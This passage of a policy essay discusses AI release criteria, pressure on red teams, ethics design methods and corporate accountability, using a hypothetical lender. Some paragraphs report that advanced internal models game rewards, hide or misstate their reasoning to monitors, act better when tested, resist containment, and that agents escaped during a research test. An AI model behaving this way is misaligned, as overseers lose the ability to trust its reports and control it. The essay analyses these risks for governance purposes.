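Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

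The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change in a personal capacity, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

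Both can be right, since a company may follow a revisable promise as written and still disappoint people who took it as firm. Whether stopping alone would make anyone safer is harder to answer. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them stops. It also makes the criterion harder for employees to apply, because an engineer can check whether a safeguard works but can hardly check what a competitor will release.

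Both companies' frameworks address catastrophes. OpenAI's covers severe harms, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, and Anthropic's covers risks such as existential threats. Either company would need a different rule for the privacy and fairness conditions that Praveen, the data scientist in the planning workshops, wanted.

### How deadlines bend a criterion

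When release depends on a test result, people with a launch date to meet may pressure whoever runs the test. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about red teaming, in which a "red team" of testers attacks a system and a "blue team", which often includes the system's developers, defends it.

Eleven of them described testing that began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before public release. By then, fixing a serious problem could be expensive and delay the launch. One tester said that on the fifth day his boss was already hinting that they "needed to let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found it could pause the sensors feeding a weather prediction system. The team had also made the system produce fake disaster reports. Managers at first considered using the reports as promotion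 on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

The red teams also tended to have less standing than the people whose work they tested. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who would probably have found it hard to block a launch.

Ren and colleagues found their participants through social media and referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and several worked at universities. The interviews therefore can't establish how common this pressure is, or whether it is worse in China than elsewhere, but they show how a company can leave its criterion unchanged on paper and weaken the test instead. When a tester of a virtual try-on app got early results that fell short of Apple's App Store standards, her team came under a lot of pressure,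 but nobody at her company could lower those standards.

The lender can't have Apple enforce its criterion, but it can have the testers report to someone outside the product's chain of command and schedule the first test early enough for the team to fix any problems. It can also allow waivers. If the chatbot fails twice in 3,000 trials and the head of lending insists on launching, she should sign a statement that the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.2%, twice the limit. A waiver is better than persuading an adviser to reclassify the two failed answers, because the limit stays in place for the next product and the company knows what risk it has accepted.

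Companies can also change the criterion. In July, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research to make clear that a model does not cross it if AI tools greatly speed up the work but the overall pace of progress holds steady or slows. The company says it wants to identify the start of a dramatic acceleration and has found this hard to define. The change may well be a fair clarification, but outsiders can't easily tell a clarification from a loosening when the company that has to meet a threshold also rewrites it, so it helps that Anthropic publishes a log of its changes.

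### Passing the test without being safe

A team can also meet a threshold honestly and miss its purpose. Some of the testers in China checked whether the system would produce any of the words on a banned list, one of which had four or five thousand entries. A system can avoid every word on such a list and still mislead people. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender. A stricter list would probably have improved that company's scores on the list but changed little else there.

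Developers train models with rewards for passing tests, and Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models get better at gaming those rewards. Her sources at the companies say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The 3/n rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in trials as in real conversations. If it can tell the two apart and behaves better in trials, 30,000 clean trials may provide no more evidence than 300.

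Thresholds are still useful because nobody should release a model that fails its test. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, but the lender can make it more informative by withholding the test messages from the development team, replacing them after each attempt, and having the advisers read a random sample of real conversations every week after launch.

### Models that stay inside the company

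Mills's report, which Axios published on 24 November 2026, is mainly about models that OpenAI and Anthropic have not released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. The models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

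OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The report is weak evidence of what proportion of staff have these doubts, because its sources are anonymous and it gives no figure more precise than "many employees". Under a release criterion, though, the burden of proof is on the people who want to release a model, not on the doubters. Those people would have trouble showing that the model is acceptable while colleagues who know it well remain unconvinced.

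One option under debate is to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would satisfy any rule about public release, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July attack on Hugging Face supports this. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a condition for public release would not have applied to it. OpenAI's review before staff use would not have caught it either, because the agents escaped during a test at the research stage. At that stage, the company has to rely on containment and rules for stopping.

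Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, by which time the model may already be in use. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions, but the public analysis is a way to examine those decisions afterwards rather than a condition for making them.

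Ordinary companies also have internal systems, such as the lender's ranking model. Only the staff who read applications use it, so a rule about products released to the public would not cover it, although it affects everyone who applies for a loan. The lender should apply its criterion before the first use that can affect anyone outside the team, even if that use is a trial in one region.

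## Wider access to design methods

A release criterion covers only the harms that somebody has thought of. The lender's debt advisers check the chatbot's answers for bad advice because the test requires it. But nobody will check whether borrowers have stopped hearing about the hardship scheme unless somebody first imagines what it is like for a borrower to type a question instead of phoning a clerk.

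Designers and user researchers use repeatable procedures, called design methods, to study users, imagine consequences or compare options. Examples include interview guides, role-plays and card exercises. Some reformers want more people at their companies to be able to use these methods. People often call this "democratising" design, but they use the word for at least three changes, which give the people involved very different amounts of power.

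### Three meanings of "democratised" design

The reformers in the planning workshops wanted the most modest change, which Gray and colleagues describe as making it easy for any designer to use suitable design methods or processes. This would give designers more say over how they study a product, but it would give no one new authority over the product itself. Suppose a designer at the lender wants to interview people whose applications the lender turned down, but her design lead expects the usual test of whether users can find the right button. After the reform, she could choose the interviews, but the product manager could still decide not to act on her findings.

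Democratising design can also mean that non-designers use its methods. The lender's data scientist might run a role-play with three engineers and a lawyer. This teaches more people the skill and may bring up a concern at a meeting no designer attends, but the head of lending still decides whether the model launches.

The most ambitious change is participatory design, in which people affected by a product help design it. In early projects in Scandinavia in the 1970s, researchers worked with trade unions to give workers influence over the computer systems their employers were introducing. Participants don't always have real authority. If the lender invites six rejected applicants to comment on a draft letter, it still decides what to do with their comments. Giving two of them a vote at the approval gate would give those two some power over whether the project continues.

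A company can give its engineers a deck of design cards and truthfully claim to have democratised design, even if its customers had no say. In some methods, employees play the affected people because this is quicker than inviting them, but an engineer playing a rejected applicant may know very little about being rejected.

### Two methods step by step

Jet Gispen's Ethical Contract takes 30 to 45 minutes. The design team completes it with the project's other stakeholders. They start from an "ethical disclaimer", an earlier exercise in which the team discusses which unethical situations it will take responsibility for. For the loan model, the six steps might go like this:

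1. The team explains its disclaimer to everyone. It has listed two situations: applicants at the bottom of the list never get an answer, and reliable payers from one neighbourhood rank too low.
2. The group collects ethical themes from these situations and defines them for this project. "Fairness" might mean that reliable payers have the same chance of reaching the top half wherever they live.
3. The group writes down who is responsible for each situation. The data scientist takes the neighbourhood problem, and the head of customer service takes the unanswered applicants.
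4. Everyone agrees on three main ethical objectives, one of which might be that every applicant gets an answer within ten days.
5. The group rewrites the design goal. "Rank applicants by how likely they are to repay" becomes "help staff answer every applicant, starting with those most likely to repay".
6. Everyone signs.

The third step may be the most useful, because the head of customer service may not have known until then that the applicants who got no answer were her responsibility. But none of the steps covers what happens if she signs the contract and then does nothing. The contract also means little to anyone who wasn't there, such as an absent head of lending.

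Judgment Call is a card game for product teams. Each player draws three cards, which give a star rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle, then writes a fictional review of the product as that stakeholder. Someone who draws two stars, a rejected applicant and transparency might write: "I applied in March. When I phoned in May, the clerk said I was still in the queue. Nobody had told me that applications in the queue were ranked."

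The cards gave the player a point of view that she doesn't normally take at work, and she found the problem of unanswered applications while trying to write a plausible review. She didn't need to know about the problem beforehand. The team still has to work out which reviews describe real risks.

### What the available methods cover

In *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods* (2023), Chivukula, Li and colleagues examined 63 methods, including both of these. They found the methods through web searches in 2020 and recorded whom each one was for, when in a project to use it, and what it produced. They worked from published descriptions, so the survey doesn't show how well the methods work. Four of the five researchers later helped run the planning workshops, which used methods from this collection.

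Of the 63 methods, 54 were meant for practitioners in industry. Among these, 28 were for design professionals, 17 for technology professionals, and only one for managers. The head of lending, who has the most authority over the loan model, would find almost nothing written for her. Twenty-eight of the 63 methods were published as academic papers, and Chivukula and colleagues point out that paywalls often keep practitioners from reading these.

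The methods also cluster in the middle of a project. Forty suited exploring a problem and 34 suited evaluating and refining a design, with some methods counted at more than one stage. Only nine, including the Ethical Contract, suited planning and scoping, when a team chooses what its model will predict, and seven suited the period around and after launch. Bringing out people's values was central to 32 methods, while building consensus was central to just two. A team that uses these methods may get a good list of people's values but little help when those values conflict.

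The collection is now fairly old, and it leaves out participatory design, accessibility methods and software for testing bias, which the researchers considered well covered elsewhere. But its lack of help with disagreement resembles a gap found in newer material. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill studied 27 AI ethics toolkits, which are packaged sets of methods and guidance. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that ethics toolkits often lack guidance on the power relations surrounding technical work. The lender's data scientist might find clear instructions for listing everyone the model affects, but nothing on how to get a budget for talking to them or what to do when the product manager refuses.

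People who build plans from such methods can repeat the omission. In *Envisioning transformation structures to support ethical mediation practices*, Chivukula and Gray (2024) analysed the shapes of 39 action plans from the workshops and two further sessions. Some were straight lines. In one, the participant would list a product's possible negative impacts, decide which the team should be responsible for, and arrive at designs that protected people's data. A plan like this has no branch for the case where somebody says no and, as Chivukula and Gray observe, treats the ethical outcome as inevitable.

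### The argument for wider access

The argument for giving more people access to design methods is that these methods reveal harms a team would otherwise miss, and that few people at a company can use them. If both claims are true, wider access should reveal more harms.

The first premise has some experimental support. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to write short stories about harms that a practitioner's own product might cause. They wanted these "sticky stories" to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In one, software schedules lift repairs by how much people use each lift. Only one employee uses the accessible lift, so the software keeps postponing its repairs until the lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

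One study tested "sticky" AI-written stories, designed to be severe and surprising, on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Compared with people who read plainer AI-written stories, those who read the sticky ones spent ten times as long identifying harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. This is fairly good evidence that the right prompt gets people to notice more harms. However, the study counted only the harms people listed, so it doesn't show whether they prevented any. Severe and surprising stories could also draw attention away from dull, common harms, such as an applicant never getting a reply.

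Interviews with people who use the Data Ethics Canvas support the same conclusion. The Canvas is a one-page sheet of questions about a project's data, the people it affects, and its possible impacts and remedies. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, publishes it for free and recorded 3,525 downloads in 2024. Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, in *Brokering Ethics*, interviewed 22 users in early 2025, and all of them said it had helped identify at least some ethical demands of a project. One said that without its questions "we may have considered one or two aspects, but not the rest". Most interviewees were champions of the tool, seven worked for its publisher, and two of the three researchers worked there part-time, so the interviews probably overstate its usefulness.

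The second premise is only partly true. Before writing their stories, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Its governance team had produced templates, workflows and training for responsible AI, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to, and another team completed them after the fact to show clients that it had complied. These people had access to the methods but didn't think the methods were relevant to their work.

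Making a method easier to pick up seems to help. An interviewee who liked that the Canvas was a single page said of longer playbooks that "just by virtue of being called a book, I'm already put off". But the lender's data scientist should find out whether her colleagues lack a method or a reason to use one, because a shared folder of worksheets will help only if they lack a method.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is about finding harms, and a reformer presumably wants the company to fix them. Suppose that each of the lender's projects contains one harm that nobody has noticed. Then:

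harms fixed = N × u × d × a

Here N is the number of projects whose teams have access to a method, u is the share of those teams that use it, d is the share of uses that reveal the harm, and a is the share of revealed harms that the company fixes. Wider access directly raises only N. The table compares a trained researcher who can work with eight teams a year and a worksheet that goes to all forty, using invented but plausible numbers:

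| | Trained researcher | Worksheet for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with access (N) | 8 | 40 |
| Share of teams that use the method (u) | 100% | 50% |
| Share of uses that reveal the harm (d) | 75% | 40% |
| Harms found | 6 | 8 |
| Share of found harms that the company fixes (a) | 50% | 25% |
| Harms fixed | 3 | 2 |

The worksheet reveals more harms, but the lender fixes fewer of them. The lender could hand out the worksheet and keep the researcher, but a manager looking for savings might decide that the company no longer needs her because everybody can now do her job.

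The main objections to wider access are that untrained people use the methods badly, that they don't have time to use them, and that nobody has to act on what they find. Each objection is a reason to expect d, u or a to be low.

### Poor use by untrained staff

Running an ethics session is harder than it looks, even for people who do it as their job. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops held at Google between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants. A facilitation team at the company designed and ran the programme, and product and research teams volunteered to take part.

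Each workshop lasted one or two days. Participants first heard a scenario about the future of their own technology and played users, regulators, affected communities and people who might abuse it. They then discussed which values were at stake, whose interests the technology affected and what their own responsibilities were. Finally, they wrote "responsibility objectives" for the project's ordinary planning documents.

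The researchers searched the best-documented workshops for episodes where people took up an ethical question or resisted it. They also drew on interviews and on observations of ten workshops to compile 24 "failure modes". In some sessions, the scenario had little to do with the team's product, or the facilitators put people off with words like "deontology". Some engineers passed responsibility to others with phrases like "that's a policy decision". Senior engineers tended to find role-play silly, although one willing participant was usually enough to get the others to join in.

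Hierarchy was a recurring problem. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first, presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat during time set aside for individual reflection. His junior colleagues said little. The facilitators then started collecting written answers before anyone spoke and invited the junior engineers by name to contribute. By the afternoon, some of them were challenging him.

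Trained facilitators ran these workshops with teams that had volunteered. A data scientist with a worksheet and a free hour will presumably do worse, and she would struggle to make a senior manager wait his turn to speak. Lange and colleagues list kinds of failure but don't measure how often each occurred, so it is hard to say how much worse she would do. They also acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the workshops' outcomes and may have judged their own programme too favourably. All of them worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind while doing the research.

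An insider also has advantages. In the interviews, fitting the scenario to the team's project stood out as the most important factor in a workshop's success. The data scientist already knows the loan model. In another Google workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the team's system, and several participants visibly withdrew until a colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and explained why the ethical point still applied. The data scientist is unlikely to make that mistake. The Data Ethics Emergency Drill uses the same kind of knowledge by having team members help write the scenario.

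Some of the remedies are also simple enough to print on the worksheet. Anyone can collect written answers before the discussion or use an example from the team's own product, but judging when to abandon the plan takes practice. In one workshop, the facilitators dropped their agenda, asked the team which technical challenge worried it most, and uncovered a conflict between fairness and growth that the team had been avoiding. The lender could reasonably send a trained facilitator to its riskiest projects and let the other teams use a worksheet, because an unskilled session may miss a lot but will often find more than no session.

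### Lack of time

Several users of the Canvas told Worth and colleagues that workshops of one to three hours were too short to assess a project properly, and especially to work out what to do next. The 45 minutes set aside for the Ethical Contract is therefore probably too short as well. But longer sessions take a lot of staff time. A one-day workshop for 12 people takes 12 working days, so running one for each of the lender's forty projects would take 480 days, more than two full-time employees work in a year.

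Teams also tend to be busiest when they most need to stop and think. At Google, teams approaching a launch or short of resources tended to postpone the workshop unless a team member pointed out the possible consequences of an ethical failure. The sticky stories experiment also suggests that extra time brings diminishing returns. If people took ten times as long to find five times as many new categories of harm, they found about half as many per minute.

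That is a better argument for spending the time unevenly than for stopping early, because the harms people find in the first few minutes may be the ones they already knew about. Suppose six people on each of the forty projects spend an hour on the Canvas, and the five most worrying projects then get a full workshop. The short sessions take 240 hours, or 30 working days, and the workshops take another 60 days, for a total of 90 days instead of 480. The short sessions will miss some projects that deserved a workshop, so the lender should also let any team ask for one.

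Time for ethics work has to appear in the team's plan, or other work will fill it. Rattay and colleagues describe a technical team at a large European city that planned its work in three-week periods and chose tasks from a shared list, the "backlog". One member, called Nadine in the paper, had the job of keeping ethics on the agenda. She rewrote the ideas from the team's ethics workshops as backlog tickets because the team would otherwise not consider them at all. This made the ideas part of normal work, but each one then had to compete with every other ticket.

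### Findings nobody has to act on

Most design methods end with a list, a map or a set of intentions. People who ran Canvas workshops were often unsure whether anyone had acted on the results, and none of the interviewees' organisations had formally evaluated whether the tool led to change. One interviewee said that the Canvas identifies a potential harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work". Two said it had helped to prevent a project from going ahead, while five said it had allowed a project to go ahead by showing that the team could deal with the concerns. Those five projects may well have been fine, but a company that mostly uses a method to reassure itself will benefit less than the number of workshops suggests.

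Practitioners often doubt that they can do much about the ethical problems they notice. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners, and 25% of respondents felt they had no power to step in when they saw an ethical problem in their company's products. A further 19% were unsure whether more senior colleagues would consider their concerns. Teaching these people a better way to notice harms doesn't give them more influence.

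It may also make them feel worse. The city in the ethnography had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data, and its ethics experts had built a toolkit to help technical teams follow it, so the reform came from management rather than from the team. In the toolkit's workshop, a team states its project's purpose and connects the manifesto's values to it. The team then scores itself on each value, lists the risks, and writes a brief on how to reduce them. The team in the ethnography had five core members, and one of its projects was a route planner for people with limited mobility. One of the researchers worked alongside the team for five weeks and joined its meetings online for about three months before and after.

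The team ran its own workshops for new projects and was keen to use the toolkit properly, but its members were anxious and frustrated, and kept asking the visiting researcher for reassurance. One said, "You can tell us what we are doing wrong!" The researchers identify this as moral stress, the anxiety people feel when they are unsure whether they can meet their moral obligations. They argue that the toolkit had unsettled the team's sense of who was responsible for what, and that neither the toolkit's designers nor the city had prepared for the effect on the staff.

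This is one small team, and some of its members' comments may have been politeness to a visiting expert. But Rattay and colleagues draw on research on nurses that links unaddressed moral stress to avoiding morally difficult situations and even leaving the job. If the same happens in technology companies, a method that keeps revealing harms nobody will fix could leave fewer people willing to use it again, so a low a in the formula would eventually lower u.

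Moral stress seems to show that the method is working, because people who have just noticed a real problem ought to be uncomfortable, and they would not protect anyone by staying ignorant of it. Their discomfort is a reason to give them some way to get the problem fixed.

When teams in the Google workshops wrote specific objectives into their planning documents, later project discussions showed signs of continued attention. There was usually little sign of this after workshops that ended in general discussion. This is some evidence that written objectives help, but the facilitators did not follow up systematically, and the teams that wrote objectives may have been more committed to begin with. Planning documents can also go out of date. A corporate restructuring changed one team's project soon after its workshop, and the team eventually shelved its objectives. However, a presentation for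 the whole company interested neighbouring teams, and people went on discussing the issues on an internal website.

A design method can also help a reformer persuade a company to adopt mandatory procedures. One interviewee in the Canvas study used the Canvas in a workshop to show senior people what they gained by looking at data ethics. The workshop led to mandatory ethics activities, with strict requirements to act on any concerns that people identified. This is a single account from someone who was probably proud of the result, but it suggests that senior people may be more willing to approve a rule after finding problems themselves.

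The lender's data scientist could ask for a smaller change, a few lines on the approval form where each team names the method it used, lists what it found, and says what it changed in response to each finding or why it changed nothing. Whoever approves the project would send the form back if those lines were blank. Teams could use the Canvas, a card game or a designer's interviews, so the company would not have to agree on one method. The product manager could still reject what the designer had learned from the people the lender turned down, but he would have to put his reasons in writing.

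## Who answers for ethical decisions

Even if the lender's product manager has to write down why he rejected the designer's findings, a bad reason will have no consequences for him unless someone reads it, asks him about it and can act on his answer.

Accountability means that one person answers to another for a particular decision, with some consequence if the answer is poor. An accountability structure specifies the two people, the decision and the consequence. At the lender, the head of lending might answer to the chief executive for how the loan model treats applicants, and lose her bonus if she keeps the model running after it fails its fairness test. Without the consequence, she could give a poor explanation and carry on. If nobody had specified the decision, she might only have to answer for the model's profits.

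People can feel responsible for a decision without having to answer for it, and the reverse. A data scientist may worry about the use of postcodes in lending decisions even if nobody will ever ask her about it, while the head of lending may have to answer for it without having thought about it. In the interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers were committed to preventing harm, but they placed the main responsibility on the users. One developer who worked on healthcare AI did feel directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

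### One harmful feature, seven truthful answers

Suppose the lender buys a "neighbourhood stability score" from a data company and adds it to the ranking model. The score depends on how often people in each postcode move house. Renters move more often than owners, so the model puts reliable payers from neighbourhoods with many renters near the bottom of the list, and some wait four months for an answer. One of them goes to a newspaper, and the chief executive asks who decided to mark people down for living among renters.

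| Who | What they can truthfully say |
|---|---|
| Data company | We sell a general-purpose score. The lender chose to use it on loan applications. |
| Product manager | I listed the data we had paid for. The data scientists decided what to use. |
| Data scientists | We used only data on the approved list, and the score improved the predictions. |
| Lawyers | We reviewed a tool for sorting a queue. Nobody mentioned neighbourhoods. |
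| Engineers | We ran the model we received, and it ran without faults. |
| Loan staff | We read applications in the order on the screen. |
| Head of lending | I approved the project after the lawyers had cleared it. |

The decision that the chief executive is asking about resulted from several people's smaller decisions, most of them reasonable given what each person knew. Researchers call this the problem of "many hands". Even if the company dismissed a data scientist over it, another team could cause the same harm next year with a different score.

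A reformer runs into unclear responsibility before any harm occurs. If a lender's data scientist proposes telling the lawyers about every new data source, the product manager can send her to the lawyers, who can send her to compliance, who can send her back to the product manager. Each may sincerely believe that the decision belongs to someone else.

### Procedures without an owner

In late 2019, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. All of them worked on responsible AI, but 11 did so as volunteers on top of their jobs, and 14 worked alone on their initiatives. One described being met with the question "Whose job is this?" when raising a new topic. Most commonly, roles were so unclear that work went undone, and nobody faced any consequence when it did. In several cases, the company created a full-time team only after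 volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

Some interviewees described better but less common arrangements, in which companies held teams to their promises, passed difficult cases up to management, and made accountability part of the ordinary workflow. The researchers also ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have a veto over whether to build a system at all, which no other consideration could overrule. These are informed opinions from people who already cared about the subject, and the study did not test whether any of the arrangements worked.

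A company can also create a procedure and then leave it without an owner. Baljević, Prior and Dovey, in *The social dynamics of ethical decision-making in a corporate entity* (2025), describe a property and construction company headquartered in the Asia-Pacific region, with about 11,000 employees. It had long claimed to judge itself on its social and environmental impact as well as its profit. In late 2019 it hired Baljević to build its data science practice, a role that introduced the "responsible use of data". She then spent 18 months studying how the company developed one digital product, keeping field notes and interviewing 19 people who worked on it.

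The company had included the ethical use of data in a "go-live" check, done before a customer started using the product. Most interviewees did not know the check existed. When Baljević asked who was responsible for monitoring it, they named nine types of role in various departments. The people in those roles seemed unaware of the duty, and some assumed a more senior colleague had it. The company also had principles for reviewing the product's development and release, but Baljević and colleagues report that nobody ever put them into practice.

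### The gap between policy and practice

Organisation researchers call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does. In one form, people don't follow the policy, as with the go-live check. In the other, they follow it, but it has little to do with the result it is supposed to achieve. The lender would have the second form if every team ran a fairness test comparing men with women while the model kept failing people from one neighbourhood.

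The second form is harder for a reformer to expose, because the paperwork is in order. Sanna Ali and colleagues argue in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that AI ethics is especially prone to it, since the outcomes are hard to measure and the pressure to act comes largely from outside the company. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but lacked the authority to require changes before a launch, and the money and staff time for work such as relabelling a flawed dataset. They had to rely on persuasion, so whether a team fixed a problem depended heavily on who was on it.

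A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and someone reviewed every launch. He said issues rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, though he may have been following every procedure he knew of.

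The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but product managers are unlikely to consult a team they have never heard of.

The property company is a clear case of decoupling, but the evidence comes largely from one side. Baljević's job there was to promote responsible data use, and she and her co-authors harshly criticize the managers who neglected it, calling the company a "kakistocracy", or rule by the least capable. The managers might have said that they had to fix a troubled product first, and nearly every interviewee did complain that the product lacked a clear direction. The finding about the nine roles is more robust because it depends on what employees disagreed about rather than on anyone's judgement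 of their bosses.

### Measures that reward a launch

People at the property company were much clearer about revenue. One interviewee said that the team didn't really care what it was building "as long as someone was going to pay us money". Technology companies often express such priorities as a "North Star" metric, the one number that every team is supposed to improve, such as the time people spend on a site. Employees' promotions depend partly on their contribution to it. One of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had once been advised that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for fairness "would have just changed everything".

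Finding such a metric is difficult. When ethics staff gave engineers tools to compare a model's results across groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost the company more than restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company kept its existing priorities. The burden of proof was on the people who were worried, whereas a release criterion would put it on those who wanted to release the feature.

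A little arithmetic shows how these incentives interact with accountability. Suppose the lender's product manager gets a $10,000 bonus for launching on time, and testing the neighbourhood score would make him miss the date. Let q be the chance that the company later discovers the harm and traces it to his decision, and L what he would then lose. If he thinks only about money, he will delay the launch when

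qL > $10,000

With seven people able to give truthful excuses, q might be 2%, and L would have to exceed $500,000 to change his mind. If his name were on the decision and somebody checked the results every month, q might be 50%, and a loss of just over $20,000 would be enough. Most product managers also care about the applicants, so the real thresholds are presumably lower. Making decisions traceable is probably easier than threatening very large penalties, which a company would hesitate to impose.

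Frequent reorganisations make it less likely that people will have to answer for their commitments. One intern had three bosses in three months, and a property company restructured three times during an 18-month study. If a product manager promises the head of data science that he will test a score after launch, and the head of data science then moves to another division, he may no longer have anyone to answer to.

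### Responsibility along a supply chain

Many AI products combine models, datasets and software from several organisations. Engineers divide software into modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) argue that this way of working also shapes how engineers think about harm. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that somebody elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

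Those who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from the consequences. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer went on to make gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain was building a translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because other people had written it, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias in the output. He believed the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Further down the chain, a technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the users, so that he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

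People inside companies passed ethics paperwork on to others too. Some teams gave it to contractors, who were poorly placed to answer for a product they worked on only temporarily. A user researcher who talked to customers thought he might have something useful to add to his company's ethics assessment, but engineers usually filled it in, and he said it "was not my role".

The engineers had a point, because the maker of a general-purpose tool can't foresee every use of it, but the maker still has some control over how it is used. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector, which finds faces in a picture, into a system that identifies people. Anyone determined could still build such a system, but it would take more work. The data company could similarly state in its contract that customers may not use the stability score to decide who gets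 credit.

Customers have the opposite problem, because they may not know what they are buying. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not see the risks its suppliers created. The supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not know about the risk, or the risk may appear only when different technologies are combined. All three could apply to the score. The data company may treat the formula as a trade secret, may never have thought about renters, and may sell a product that is harmless until someone uses it to rank loan applicants. The paper proposes dividing responsibility by what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the company using the AI still primarily responsible. This seems fair to the applicants, who chose the lender and have probably never heard of the data company.

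Widder and Nafus suggest several ways to restore accountability along the supply chain. The most modest is a document that accompanies a model, in which each engineer records the flaws they know about. Customers could also make suppliers answer questions about their data as a condition of the contract. More radically, developers could stop making general-purpose parts and build each system with the people it will affect, which would be slow and expensive. For the lender, the contract is probably the best place to start, because the data company wants the sale and the lender can refuse to buy.

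### What persists in 2026

Most of these interviews are several years old, and many companies have added review procedures since then. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people in policing, business, research and survivor support who worked on AI systems for combating human trafficking (*Beyond the principle-practice gap*, 2026). They had chosen a field with an obvious moral purpose, so one might expect them to be more willing than most to answer for their work.

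Some of them still passed responsibility to others. A technology developer said that ethical questions belonged to the "applicator" of a technology, because its creator could never know how people would use it. This closely resembles the argument about pipe-making machinery. An investigator who collected personal data from the dark web and other sources said that after several layers of validation it was "up to the courts to decide". Profit can't fully explain this habit if it also appears in work like theirs, though an interviewee who worked on business software did say that most companies didn't care about the issue and acted under pressure from investors.

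Others wanted to act but couldn't. One, who was developing a tool to detect forced labour at sea, concluded that the work required spending time with the tool's future users, but the fellowship funding it provided no money, contacts or mandate for that. Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish such cases from those in which people never notice a harm, notice it but prioritise something else, or design a safeguard that later disappears. A clearer accountability structure would help in some of these cases but would do little about harms nobody has noticed, which the design methods need to address.

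The study shows that experienced people who care about harm still place the responsibility for it elsewhere. With only fourteen participants from one unusual field, it can't show whether companies in general have improved since 2019.

### The case for a named owner, and against

The obvious remedy is to make one named person responsible for each decision. The chief executive would then know whom to ask about the neighbourhood score, and the data scientist would know whom to persuade. A clear mandate can also make it easier to refuse a request. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed a researcher who handled data about trafficking victims in a unit devoted to protecting them. The unit did not share that data with the police.

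The word "owner" can mislead. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large companies with offices in California, most of whom had ethics somewhere in their job description. They explain that in corporate language, the owner of a project typically oversees it across the organisation without bearing sole responsibility for it. An "ethics owner" can therefore give talks, run workshops and advise on products without being able to stop those products. The interviewees weren't sure where in the company their job belonged, since legal, policy, research and product design all had some claim to it. They also felt pressure to avoid any procedure that looked like a roadblock, because product teams could ignore it.

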